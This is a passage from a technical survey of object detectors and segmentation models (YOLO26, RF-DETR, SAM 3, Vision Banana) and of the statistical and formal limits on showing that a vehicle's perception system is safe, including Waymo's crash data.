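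YOLO26, from the company Ultralytics, makes this step optional. Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Ultralytics YOLO26*, put two prediction heads on one backbone. For each true object, the *one-to-many* head trains ten grid positions to report it, which provides plenty of examples to learn from but produces duplicates. The *one-to-one* head trains only the best position, much as a transformer detector matches a single query. The total loss is

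`L = α · L_one-to-many + (1 − α) · L_one-to-one`

and α falls from 0.8 to 0.1 over the course of training, so that the easier task shapes the features first. In an experiment with a small model, this schedule scored 46.7 mAP, compared with 46.4 for equal weights throughout. In use, the detector runs the one-to-one head by default and returns at most 300 boxes without NMS.

The often quoted range for YOLO26, 40.9 to 57.5 mAP across five sizes, comes from the one-to-many head with NMS. The default head scores 40.1 to 56.9. Ultralytics reports times of 1.7 to 11.8 milliseconds per image on a T4 GPU. On an ordinary server processor, the smallest model takes 39 milliseconds and the largest takes 526, which is about two images a second.

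Two smaller changes improve detection of very small and very large objects. An object less than 8 pixels wide, such as a distant pedestrian, can fall between grid points, and in earlier versions it might contribute nothing to training. YOLO26 treats any side shorter than 8 pixels as 16 pixels long when it selects grid positions, but still trains the box to fit the true outline. This raised the AP for small objects from 29.0 to 29.6. Earlier versions also limited how far a box could extend from its grid position. On the coarsest grid, the limit was 480 pixels. Removing it raised the AP for large objects by 2.2 points on images 1,280 pixels square.

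### Speed and accuracy together

The three papers give these results for COCO's validation images and a T4. Figures in brackets are for YOLO26 with NMS.

| Detector | mAP | Milliseconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| YOLO26, nano | 40.1 (40.9) | 1.7 |
| RF-DETR, nano | 48.0 | 2.3 |
| RT-DETRv4, small | 49.7 | 3.7 |
| RF-DETR, medium | 54.7 | 4.4 |
| YOLO26, medium | 52.5 (53.1) | 4.7 |
| RT-DETRv4, large | 55.4 | 8.1 |
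| YOLO26, extra large | 56.9 (57.5) | 11.8 |
| RT-DETRv4, extra large | 57.0 | 12.9 |
| RF-DETR, 2XL | 60.1 | 17.2 |

RF-DETR scores highest at around 4.5 milliseconds, and the largest YOLO26 and RT-DETRv4 score about the same. The detector built on the frozen 7-billion-parameter DINOv3 scored 65.6 in a single pass, so a fast detector now comes within six points of it with about a fiftieth of the parameters. Jocher and colleagues argue that choosing a detector involves more than comparing accuracy on one processor. Transformer detectors often rely on special operations that cheaper chips handle badly, whereas YOLO26 uses mostly standard ones and exports to 19 formats. Some of those formats can't run the default head, so the export program automatically switches to the other one. An engineer who tested the default head could end up installing a detector that computes its output differently.

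The times come from different teams, so small differences between them mean little. Robinson and colleagues found that one paper had reported a rival model running 25% faster than the model's own developers had reported, and they traced most such discrepancies to processors that slow down as they heat up. To avoid this, they pause for 200 milliseconds between images. This makes their times repeatable, but the times don't measure how fast a detector runs on continuous video.

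Robinson and colleagues also found that some papers measure speed on one version of a network and accuracy on another. Engineers usually convert a network from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers to make it run faster. When Robinson and colleagues converted a detector called D-FINE with its developers' own export code, its score fell from 55.1 to 0.5. Changing one export setting brought it back to 55.0. The medium version of YOLO11, YOLO26's predecessor, scored 48.3 in their tests, compared with a published 51.5. They recommend reporting speed and accuracy for the same file, which is also the file a safety assessor would need to examine.

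COCO scores may overstate how well detectors perform when developers have tuned them on COCO, because developers often compare settings on the validation images and then report their best score on the same images. Robinson and colleagues therefore also used Roboflow100-VL, a collection of 100 varied datasets from Roboflow, the company that developed RF-DETR. D-FINE's medium version scores 6.0 points higher than an older detector, RT-DETR, on COCO but only 1.0 point higher on Roboflow100-VL. The nano and medium versions of YOLO11 differ by 11.2 points on COCO and by 1.5 on Roboflow100-VL. RF-DETR's 2XL version scores 63.3 on Roboflow100-VL, a point above a much slower model that can also take text prompts.

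### Naming the object in words

These detectors can detect only the categories they were trained on. COCO has 80, and the traffic cone is not one of them. *Open-vocabulary* models avoid this limit by taking the category as text. The most influential recent one is Meta's SAM 3, released in November 2025 (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, *SAM 3*, 2025; conference version, ICLR 2026). The user enters a short noun phrase such as "traffic cone", and the model returns a separate mask for every cone in the image. The user can also draw a box around one example, or combine the example with a phrase.

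SAM 3's backbone is a version of Perception Encoder, Meta's caption-trained model, and the developers trained it further along with the detector. A text encoder turns the phrase into vectors, and a fusion network uses attention to add information from those vectors to the image features. The same photograph therefore produces different features for the phrase "traffic cone" than for "pedestrian". A DETR-style decoder then uses 200 object queries, each of which produces a box, a mask and a score for how well the object fits the phrase.

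A query concentrates on one region, but deciding whether an object is present at all may take the whole picture. SAM 3 separates the two tasks. One extra vector, the *presence token*, gives the probability that the concept appears anywhere in the image, and the queries only have to locate it. The final score of query *i* is

`score_i = P(concept is in the image) · P(query i matches it, given that it is)`

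The model multiplies each query's match score by the presence score and keeps the object if the result is at least 0.5. For example, it keeps an object with a match score of 0.9 if the presence score is 0.95, because the product is 0.86, but rejects it if the presence score is 0.4.

Meta measures the result with cgF1, the product of two scores, scaled so that 100 is perfect. The first is an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, for the masks in images that contain the object. The second is the correlation between the model's yes-or-no answers about whether the object is present and the truth, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. In a short training run, the presence token raised cgF1 by 1.5 points. The correlation rose from 0.77 to 0.82, while the mask score fell from 65.4 to 63.4.

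Training with phrases for absent objects made a bigger difference. When the developers added 30 plausible but incorrect phrases per image, the correlation rose from 0.44 to 0.68, while the mask score hardly changed.

The presence score can also suppress objects that the rest of the network has located. Wu, Liu and Zhen (2026), in *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects*, tested this on a standard set of photographs of transparent objects. SAM 3 reported at least one object in 93% of the images when prompted with "glass", but in only 1% when prompted with "see-through object". Yet the map of matching pixels that SAM 3 computes before applying the presence score was nearly as accurate for the second prompt (IoU 0.84) as for the first (0.88). On photographs of camouflaged animals, the prompt "camouflaged object" produced a detection in only 2% of images. Fixing the presence score at 1, with nothing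 else changed, raised the IoU of the detected masks from 0.01 to 0.47.

Fixing the score at 1 does not solve the problem in general, because the model can then no longer answer "none". Wu and colleagues instead trained a second branch for such concepts, with its own presence decoder. Two phrases that a person would treat as equivalent can produce opposite results in SAM 3, so the exact wording of the prompt is part of the configuration when testing it as a component.

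### How SAM 3 got its training data

No existing dataset had masks for millions of different phrases, so Carion and colleagues built one in stages, using SAM 3 itself to draw most of the masks. In the first stage, a captioning program proposed phrases for each image and an earlier model drew candidate masks. People then checked whether each mask was good and whether the masks covered every instance of the phrase, and they corrected the images that failed the second check. This produced 4.3 million image-phrase pairs, which the team used to train the first version of SAM 3.

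In the second stage, the team trained Llama 3.2, a multimodal language model, on those human decisions to make both checks. This roughly doubled the annotation rate and let people concentrate on the failures. The team retrained SAM 3 repeatedly as data came in, and later stages added new kinds of image and then video. The main collection has 5.2 million images and 4 million distinct phrases. A further 1.4 billion masks come from a version of the process without human annotators.

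Much of SAM 3's performance comes from its training data. In short training runs, a model trained only on existing public datasets scored 23.7 cgF1, and one trained on all the data scored 47.4. The Llama checkers are better than SAM 3 at judging whether an object is present. Replacing SAM 3's presence score with the checker's raised the finished model's score from 54.0 to 61.2, but requires running a language model on every image. Human annotators score 72.8 on the same test.

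### SAM 3's results, and its successors

SAM 3 reaches a mask AP of 48.8 on LVIS, a benchmark with over a thousand categories, without training on LVIS images (the paper's results table lists 48.5). Mask AP works like box AP but compares outlines. The best earlier score without training on LVIS images was 38.5. On COCO boxes, again without training on that dataset, SAM 3 scores 56.4, close to the score of the largest YOLO26 model.

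SAM 3's biggest lead is on SA-Co/Gold, where it scores 54.1 cgF1 and the strongest earlier model scores 24.6. Meta built this benchmark with much the same process as SAM 3's training data, so SAM 3, unlike its rivals, was trained on similar phrases and images. Three people independently annotated every test item, which makes the reference answers trustworthy but doesn't remove that advantage.

SAM 3 does much worse on specialised images. On Roboflow100-VL it scores 15.2 mAP when given only the category names, slightly below an older and smaller text-prompted detector at 15.7. Training on ten examples per category raises the score to 36.5. RF-DETR's 63.3 on this collection came from full training on each dataset, which suggests that an engineer with a fixed list of objects and enough labelled images should still train a specialised model.

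For video, SAM 3 adds a tracker that shares the detector's backbone. The two parts have conflicting aims, because a detector should produce similar features for all pedestrians and a tracker has to tell them apart. The developers therefore trained the detector first, froze the backbone and then trained the tracker. On each new frame the system performs three steps:

`predicted masks = propagate(masks from the previous frame)`
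`new masks = detect(current frame, phrase)`
`masks = match_and_update(predicted masks, new masks)`

The first step uses a memory of each object's appearance in earlier frames. The last step pairs predicted and new masks by IoU and starts a new track for any unmatched detection. To keep errors from accumulating, the system suppresses tracks that go several frames without a supporting detection and periodically replaces the tracker's mask with a confident new detection. On one of Meta's video benchmarks, the complete system scored 30.3 cgF1, compared with 25.7 for a simpler method that linked separate detections from frame to frame.

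SAM 3 takes 30 milliseconds to process a single image on an H200, a far more powerful processor than a T4. On video, it originally processed each tracked object separately and stayed near real time for only about five objects. Meta's *SAM 3.1* (2026), released on 27 March, processes up to 16 objects together. This doubles the speed from 16 to 32 frames a second on an H100 for videos with a moderate number of objects. The model card lists a sevenfold speedup at 128 objects and better tracking on six of seven benchmarks. The presence problem remains, as Wu and colleagues found that SAM 3.1 accepts and rejects almost the same prompts as SAM 3.

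### From the image to the space around a vehicle

A vehicle needs the positions of objects in metres, which a box in an image does not provide. It also has several cameras, and a lorry alongside may appear partly in two of them. Multi-camera detectors address both problems by placing their queries in the three-dimensional space around the vehicle instead of in an image.

Each query has a reference point, for example 2 metres to the right of a camera and 20 metres ahead. The program knows where every camera is mounted and how its lens behaves, so it can calculate where this point would appear in each image. For a simple lens, the horizontal distance from the image centre is

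`u = f · X / Z`

where *f* is the focal length in pixels, *X* the distance to the side and *Z* the distance ahead. With *f* = 1,000, the point lies 100 pixels right of centre. The query collects the image features at that spot from every camera that can see the point, updates its estimate and repeats the process in the next layer. Its output is a box in space with a length, width, height, heading and speed. Training matches queries to true objects one to one, as before.

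Distance is hard to estimate from a camera because the formula gives the same 100 pixels for a point 2.2 metres to the right and 22 metres ahead. Geometry alone can't separate the two points in one image, so the network has to rely on learned cues, such as how tall people usually are or where their feet meet the road. A second camera or an earlier frame can help. Lidar, which times reflected laser pulses, measures the distance directly.

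*Bird's-eye-view* detectors use a grid of queries that covers the ground like a map. A grid of 200 × 200 cells, each half a metre wide, covers an area 100 metres square. Each cell collects image features at several heights above its patch of road, and together the cells form one feature map that combines all the cameras. The detector can shift the previous map to allow for the vehicle's own motion and compare it with the current one to help estimate speeds. The feature map can feed an object detector, a lane detector and a planner.

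*Occupancy* models divide the space above the map into small blocks called voxels and predict whether each is free or filled, usually with a label. If the map has 16 layers, the model makes 640,000 predictions. A mattress on the road may match none of the detector's categories and so get no box, but an occupancy model can still mark the space as filled. However, filled voxels don't by themselves show where one object ends and the next begins.

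These models have their own measures. On nuScenes, a driving benchmark recorded with six cameras, a detection counts as correct if its centre on the ground lies close enough to the true centre. The benchmark averages the AP over limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres, then combines it with five kinds of error, in position, size, heading, speed and attributes such as whether a car is parked:

`NDS = (5 · mAP + Σ (1 − min(1, error))) / 10`

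A detector with an mAP of 0.50 and errors that add up to 1.5, none of them above 1, scores (2.5 + 3.5) / 10 = 0.60. The most generous distance limit counts a pedestrian as detected even when the detector places them 3 metres from their true position. An error that large could cause an emergency braking system to place a pedestrian on the pavement when they are on the road.

### General multimodal models against specialists

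A general multimodal model accepts images and text and can find requested objects by writing out their coordinates. In 2025 such models were well behind specialist models at this task. In Carion and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 scored 13.0 cgF1 on Meta's SA-Co/Gold, compared with 54.1 for SAM 3. On 13 varied detection datasets, Gemini 2.5 scored 33.7 mAP and SAM 3 scored 61.0. The two were nearly level on one object-counting benchmark, where Gemini 2.5 got 92.4% correct and SAM 3 got 93.8%.

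Gemini scored low on SA-Co/Gold because its masks were worse than SAM 3's (46.1 against 66.1) and its answers about whether the object was present were much worse (a correlation of 0.29 against 0.82). With the same masks but SAM 3's presence correlation, Gemini would have scored about 38.

One way to close the gap is for the general model to use the specialist as a tool. In Meta's SAM 3 Agent, a language model turns a complex request into simple phrases, passes them to SAM 3, inspects the masks and tries again if they look wrong. *LLMSeg* (2026) compares SAM 3 with and without such help on descriptions of particular objects. SAM 3 scores between 28 and 44 across the test sets when it is prompted directly with the description, and between 68 and 78 when Gemini 3.7 Flash controls it. SAM 3 is designed to accept only simple noun phrases, so most of this gain comes from interpreting the language.

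Smaller models can combine the two abilities in one network. *Falcon Perception* (March 2026), for example, reports that its model is competitive on SA-Co and matches or beats the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, a general model, at finding objects by their position or their relation to other objects. The comparison with Qwen3-VL uses a benchmark designed by Falcon Perception's developers. Qwen3-VL outputs only boxes, so the testers had to use an older SAM to turn them into masks.

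Another approach starts from image generators. In *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners*, Gabeur, Long and colleagues (2026) further trained Google's generator Nano Banana Pro on a small amount of perception data. The resulting model, Vision Banana, gives its answers as images. The prompt might ask for every skateboard in pure yellow, and a short program then reads the yellow pixels as the mask. For depth, the colours stand for distances. In Google's own tests, Vision Banana scored 69.9 mIoU on Cityscapes, compared with 65.2 for SAM 3, and neither model had trained on that dataset. It also scored slightly higher than a specialist depth-estimation model.

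Google released neither the model nor its data, but Jadon, Pariza and colleagues (2026) reproduced the approach in *Open Vision Banana* with public generators and 2.1 million public training examples. Their 9-billion-parameter model averages 65.6 on Cityscapes in a single pass, about the same as SAM 3. It often outlines a region correctly but paints it in another class's colour. Jadon and colleagues remove many of these errors by segmenting each image 20 times, assigning the colours to classes at random in each pass, and taking a majority vote for every pixel. This raises the score to 73.9.

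Their November 2026 comparison includes some specialist models that were trained on the benchmark's own data and some that were not. Higher scores are better throughout.

| Benchmark | Specialist, trained on it | Specialist, not trained on it | Vision Banana | Open Vision Banana, 9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes (street scenes) | 84.2 | 65.2 | 69.9 | 73.9 |
| SA-Co/Gold (every instance of a phrase) | 61.2 | 24.6 | 47.5 | 37.4 |
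| RefCOCOg (one described object) | 83.8 | 73.4 | 73.8 | 57.4 |
| ReasonSeg (requests that need reasoning) | 65.0 | 77.0 | 79.3 | 67.1 |

General models, once far behind specialists, now match or beat them on datasets the specialists weren't trained on. Specialists with the right training data still lead by a wide margin on street scenes and on outlining individual objects. Some results also combine the two kinds of model. SAM 3 scored 61.2 on SA-Co/Gold with a Llama checker, and its scores of 73.4 and 77.0 were achieved with Gemini 2.5 Pro directing it. Vision Banana had help from a Gemini model on SA-Co/Gold and ReasonSeg.

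They differ more clearly in speed. Open Vision Banana builds each answer in 28 steps, and its best Cityscapes score took 20 passes, or 560 steps, per image. A detector such as YOLO26 runs a much smaller network once. The generator also starts from random noise. Unless the operator fixes that noise, the same photograph can produce a different mask each time, and a test result for one mask may not hold for the next.

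## What test scores and mileage can establish

Even if a pedestrian detector made no mistakes on 5,000 test images, which no detector described so far comes close to doing, it could still fail often enough to matter on a road. Given two assumptions about the images, we can calculate how high its failure rate could be with simple arithmetic.

### The rule of three

If a detector fails on a random image with probability *p*, the chance that it passes *n* independent images is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A clean run can rule out only those values of *p* that would have made it a surprise. Statisticians usually draw the line at a 5% chance, which gives the 95% upper bound:

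`(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n`

For 5,000 images the bound is 0.0006, or 6 failures in 10,000. At that failure rate, a detector connected to a camera that supplies ten images a second would get about 22 of the 36,000 images wrong each hour. The true rate may be far lower, but this test can't establish that. If the detector fails during the test, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n* for one failure and 7.8/*n* for three.

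Under the rule, modest requirements can be checked with few test cases. Borg and colleagues allowed SMIRK's detector to miss 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres, and detecting about 43 independent pedestrians without a miss would be enough to support that figure. A requirement a thousand times stricter would take about 43,000.

### A billion hours

Some aviation requirements allow about one failure in a billion hours. By the same rule, showing a failure rate that low takes 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years of running one device.

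*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) made this argument about ordinary flight software. Its target was a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight, or one in ten billion per hour. A computer that just met this target would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the average wait for the first failure to 114 years. Reliably distinguishing such a computer from one ten times worse would require waiting for a third failure, which would take an average of 342 years.

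Butler and Finelli also considered several ways around the problem, such as fixing each fault and extrapolating from the improvement. In an experiment they reanalysed, a program's failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to reach the target, and finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years. Such extrapolation is even less reliable for a neural network, because retraining it to fix one failure can introduce others.

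Redundancy is another option. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours, independently, they fail together once in 10 billion hours. But testers can't confirm that the failures are independent without waiting for joint failures, which again takes too long. Two detectors that share a backbone are also unlikely to fail independently.

Faster testing helps more than it did in 1993, but not enough. At ten images a second, 3 billion hours come to 108 trillion images. The smallest YOLO26 takes 1.7 milliseconds per image, so 10,000 processors could process them all in about seven months, but someone would have to collect that many new images and establish the right answer for each.

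Testing is practical for some systems. By Butler and Finelli's figures, a program that handles one input a day, and takes a tenth of a second to test on each, needs only 1.3 years of testing. A camera-based detector is far harder to test because it handles many inputs per second. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case and should do so where they can, though he doubts that it is practical in every case.

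Another way to claim a very low failure rate is to assume a shape for the part of the distribution that nobody has sampled. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose certificates based on a tool called RoMA. It makes many small random changes to an image, records the highest score that the network gives any wrong label, and fits a normal curve to those scores, transforming them first if necessary. The area under the curve's tail is the estimated probability of a confident mistake, even if none occurred in the sample. On networks with 300 neurons, small enough for an exact count, RoMA's estimates were within 1% of the true probabilities. This is good evidence that RoMA can estimate ordinary failure rates, but little evidence that it can estimate a rate of one in a billion, where the estimate depends almost entirely on the assumed curve. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the normal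 assumption does not always hold and that the result depends on how the inputs were sampled.

### Why video frames count for less

The 3/*n* rule treats every image as a separate trial. At ten frames a second, 5,000 consecutive frames cover just over eight minutes of driving, perhaps along one street in one kind of light. A detector that finds a pedestrian in one frame will probably find the same person in the next, because the person and the background look almost the same.

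A standard correction estimates how many independent images a set of clips is worth. If each clip has *m* frames and the correlation between results within a clip is ρ, then

`effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)`

With 100 clips of 50 frames and a correlation of 0.8 between frames in the same clip, the 5,000 frames provide about as much information as 124 independent images. This raises the bound from 0.06% to 2.4%, making it 40 times weaker. Filming new streets improves the bound, but adding more frames from the same clips barely changes it.

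A test run without errors is also weaker evidence than the rule implies if developers used the test images to choose between versions of a network, as they often do with COCO.

### When the images change

The second assumption is that the detector will meet the same mix of images in use as in the test. Even when it does, the bound applies only to the average error rate over that mix. Suppose one image in 10,000 shows a person in a wheelchair, and a detector misses every one of them but makes no other errors. It still has a 61% chance of making no errors on the 5,000 test images. Its overall error rate of 1 in 10,000 would be within the bound of 6 in 10,000, even though it never detects a person in a wheelchair.

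Changes in the mix of images can lower scores more. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from the driving dataset BDD100K and tested them on another dataset, ACDC, with 490 images in fog, 1,661 in rain, 496 in snow and 487 at night. Night was the worst condition, with mAP falling by up to 62.9%, which would take a detector from 0.60 in daylight to 0.22. DETR was the least robust of the five and kept 69% of its clear-weather score on average. Scores fell most for buses and least for cars, although the night images contain only 57 buses.

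The study shows that a good daytime score reveals little about how a detector will perform in conditions missing from its training data. The figures do not measure the effect of weather alone, since the datasets come from different countries and cameras. Few developers would train a road detector without any night images, and the newest model in the study is YOLO11m.

Artificially corrupting images gives a more controlled comparison because the scene stays the same. *COCO-C* applies 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur and simulated weather, to COCO images at five levels of severity. *VLOD-TTA* (2025) reports that the mAP of YOLO-World, an open-vocabulary detector, falls close to zero under severe noise and pixelation. Adapting the detector to the incoming images recovered some of the loss, particularly under moderate corruption, but this adaptation changes the detector after engineers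 have tested it.

Artificial corruption is only a partial substitute for real conditions. In *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the two by testing 44 classifiers on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, both artificially corrupted and rephotographed from screens and prints under 216 capture conditions. In the harshest capture conditions, the classifiers' mean accuracy was below 20%. The researchers then used the artificial corruptions to predict which pictures would fail in the milder conditions. Testing only the 20% of pictures predicted to be riskiest missed a third of the failures on screens and more than half of those on prints, though it found far more than testing a random 20% would have.

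Newer backbones have narrowed the gap considerably on some tests. The detector built on the frozen DINOv3 does about as well on COCO-O's shifted images (66.4 mAP) as on COCO. Based on earlier detectors' results, a typical detector with the same COCO score would be expected to reach only 29.6 on COCO-O. *DINOv3* reports the difference, 36.8, as "effective robustness".

It is less clear how much of this carries over to driving. COCO-O's unusual images may be fairly similar to some of the 1.7 billion web pictures used to train the backbone, and DINOv3's advantage disappeared on the industrial X-rays described earlier. One encouraging result for driving comes from *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (2026), which adds features from Meta's SAM to a detector that combines several sensors and reports substantially better robustness across 27 kinds of corruption.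 The gain depends heavily on the quality of those features, so the detector is also weak where SAM is weak.

An engineer can also measure whether a guarantee still applies in a new environment. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) record runs in one environment, estimate a range for each error probability, and use these ranges to calculate a minimum probability of safe operation, 1 − β. They then collect runs in the new environment and estimate the probability, 1 − γ, that its error rates lie within the old ranges. They can then say, with confidence 1 − γ, that the system is safe in the new environment with probability at least 1 − β. If the new environment is very different, the confidence falls sharply, as it should, and the guarantee becomes worthless. The method requires data from the new environment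 before anyone can rely on the guarantee there, and so far they have tried it only on two simple simulated tasks.

### Wrong labels and saturated benchmarks

The test also needs correct labels. If 1% of the labels on 5,000 images are wrong, a perfect detector will appear to fail 50 times. Counting those as real failures puts the upper bound on its failure rate at about 1.3%, some 20 times higher than if it had passed on every image. A detector that did pass on all 5,000 would be more worrying, because it would have reproduced 50 human mistakes, perhaps after seeing the test images in training.

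Engineers can recheck every image on which the detector and the label disagree. This corrects the false alarms but leaves the cases where both are wrong in the same way. Such cases are likely when annotators start from a model's proposed boxes, because they may also miss objects that the model missed.

Label errors matter more as scores rise. The 0.2-point gap between SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder on ImageNet is a difference of 100 images out of the 50,000 in the validation set, and each score could be off by about 0.3 points either way by chance alone. Wei and colleagues note that alternative annotations of ImageNet also change which answers count as correct. Such a benchmark can't show which of the best models is safer, though it can still identify a bad one.

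### What driverless fleets add

Fleet operators can address the shortage of evidence directly by putting thousands of vehicles on real roads and counting the crashes. This doesn't require labeled images, and rare events occur naturally in real driving.

In 2016 the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, estimated that driverless vehicles would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show that they match human drivers. The figure comes from applying the 3/*n* rule to a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a US rate of 1.34 for 2022, which lowers the requirement to about 224 million miles.

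The robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. This total is not enough to settle the question of fatalities, because RAND's figure applies only if none occur. Waymo does not report fatalities separately because, it says, it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant comparison in the areas where it operates. It also advises against comparing its cars with a national average, since crash rates vary widely by location. Its published comparison uses human crash records from the same areas and excludes freeways.

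| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

The first row represents about three crashes in 271.3 million miles, where human drivers would have had about 58. Even the upper bound for three events, 7.8 crashes, is about a seventh of the human figure, so chance can't plausibly explain the difference.

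Peer-reviewed studies and outside researchers have also found that Waymo's vehicles crash less often than human drivers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two journal papers by Waymo's researchers. The first covered 7.1 million miles and found 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers have. The second covered 56.7 million miles and found that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which is independent of Waymo, released its own analysis, *Rise of the machines*, in July 2026. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports of 736 crashes involving several companies' automated vehicles and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes in 50 million driverless miles, which is 68% below the human rate (95% interval, 60% to 75%).

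The evidence is weaker for specific kinds of crashes. Waymo's cars had three of these crashes with cyclists, and the interval for that rate runs from about 0.4 to 3.7 times the human rate. The cars had no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles, but human drivers would be expected to have only about one over that distance, so a fleet only as safe as human drivers would have roughly a one-in-three chance of having none.

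Some critics also question the comparison itself, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). They argue that comparing new, sensor-laden cars with a human fleet that has old vehicles and distracted drivers mostly shows the value of automatic braking. Insurance data partly address this objection. A study of 25.3 million miles, described in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), found 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than for human drivers overall and 90% fewer than for drivers of recent models, so better cars explain little of the difference. The Infobae article also quotes safety researcher Phil Koopman's objection, which no average can resolve, that aggregate figures can understate unusual failures.

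Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS's 64 crashes were empty, which lowers the number of people at risk of injury. But airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes in which they deployed are down by 82% as well.

Fleet data are therefore strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers where they operate, but they fall far short of supporting a billion-hour claim. Waymo's whole record amounts to about 14 million hours, assuming an average speed of 20 miles per hour. Waymo (2026) had reported 220 million miles to the end of March, so the fleet now adds about 50 million miles a quarter. At that pace, 3 billion hours would take 300 years. Human driving is a much easier standard to test against, since people have a serious crash about once in 240,000 hours at the same speed.

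### The whole vehicle and its next update

A crash rate measures the whole service, including several kinds of sensor, planning software, remote assistants and the choice of streets, so it does not give the perception model's error rate. If a detector misses a pedestrian in one frame but finds them in the next, or another sensor detects the person, the miss does not appear in the crash data. Crashes also depend on other people. Teoh and colleagues judged that Waymo's car was, or may have been, the main contributor to only 10 of the 64 crashes.

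Waymo's record can't support a claim about another company's camera system, even if both use the same backbone. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other companies or to places where Waymo has yet to operate. The cities in Waymo's data get little or no snow, for example. The researchers also stress that crashing less often than humans does not by itself make a vehicle safe, since the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers.

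The record also combines many versions of the software and hardware. Waymo says, correctly, that splitting the miles between releases would weaken the statistics, but combining them means that the headline figure doesn't describe any single perception model. When engineers replace that model, direct road evidence about the new one starts from zero. At 50 million miles a quarter, the fleet would need about a day and a half without an injury crash to show a lower rate than human drivers, and about four weeks without a serious injury crash. For fatal crashes, using the national rate, it would need more than 13 months. A company that updates its perception model every few months would therefore never complete the fatality test on any single version.

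Miles driven with the old model still have some value, because engineers can run the new model on the recordings and look for objects that the old one detected and the new one misses. But the old software was driving when the recordings were made. If the car would have braked earlier or changed lanes with the new model, the rest of the recording doesn't show what its cameras would have seen, and engineers have to simulate that.

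Waymo uses a *safety case*, a structured argument backed by test results, to decide whether a new release is ready. It then uses the crash data to check that this process works. A good record for earlier releases is a reason to trust the process that approved them. Whether the next release deserves the same trust depends on how much has changed and whether the tests would detect a new kind of failure.

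## Why it is hard to write down what a perception model must do

A proof about a new perception model could be ready before the model reaches the road, while evidence from driving could not. But the proof needs a formal specification, which is a precise statement of what the model must do, in a form a program can check. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) listed formal specification among five main challenges in verifying systems that use machine learning. In 2025 Peper and colleagues still counted it among the main obstacles for systems that rely on cameras.

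### A network with requirements that engineers can write down

It is much easier to specify what a network must do when its inputs are physical quantities. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, and its best-known version in verification research consists of 45 small neural networks. Each takes five numbers: the distance to another aircraft, two angles describing where that aircraft is and where it is heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The network scores five possible turn advisories, and the system issues the one with the lowest score.

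An engineer can state a requirement directly in these terms. For example, if the other aircraft is near, straight ahead and approaching, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. "Near" becomes a range of distances and "straight ahead" a range of angles, so the requirement consists of five input ranges and a comparison of outputs.

Researchers wrote ten such properties. The annual verification contest checks four of them on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 instances. Early attempts at verification took seconds to days, and some never finished. In the 2025 contest, described by Kaulen and colleagues, three tools solved all 186 instances with a limit of about two minutes per instance. They proved that the property held in 139 and found counterexamples in the other 47.

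Ten properties do not fully define good collision-avoidance advice, but they are written in terms of quantities that the network receives as input. A pedestrian detector receives only pixel values. A colour image 640 pixels square has about 1.2 million of them, and none stands for a person or a distance.

### The argument that the intended property cannot be proved

The case against proving that a detector works has four steps:

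1. A proof needs a specification.
2. A specification for "detect every pedestrian" needs a definition of which pixel arrays show a pedestrian.
3. No such definition exists apart from human judgement or another learned model.
4. Therefore nobody can prove the intended property, only substitutes for it.

Written out, the intended property would be

`for every image x: if pedestrian_in(x), then detector(x) reports it`

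Engineers have the detector but not the function `pedestrian_in`. *CAMUS* (2019), which proposes building specifications with simulators, points out that anyone who could work out without mistakes how many pedestrians are in an image and where they are would already have solved the perception problem.

A proof needs a specification, but the specification doesn't have to describe the perception model's output. *VERIFAI* (2019), which introduces a toolkit for analysing systems that contain learned parts, calls writing a formal specification for perception "extremely difficult, if not impossible". It specifies the behaviour of the whole system instead, for example that a car must not hit anyone. Engineers then don't have to define a pedestrian in pixels, but to prove such a property they still need a model of which images the camera will produce.

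The need for a definition in pixels also depends on where the specification starts. *CAMUS* starts from the scene. An engineer chooses the scene *s*, including where every pedestrian stands, and a simulator draws the image:

`for every scene s: detector(simulator(s)) reports every pedestrian in s`

In a simulator, the engineer knows where the pedestrians are without having to recognise them. But "pedestrian" then means whatever the simulator draws as one, so the property doesn't cover a real person who looks different from the simulated ones.

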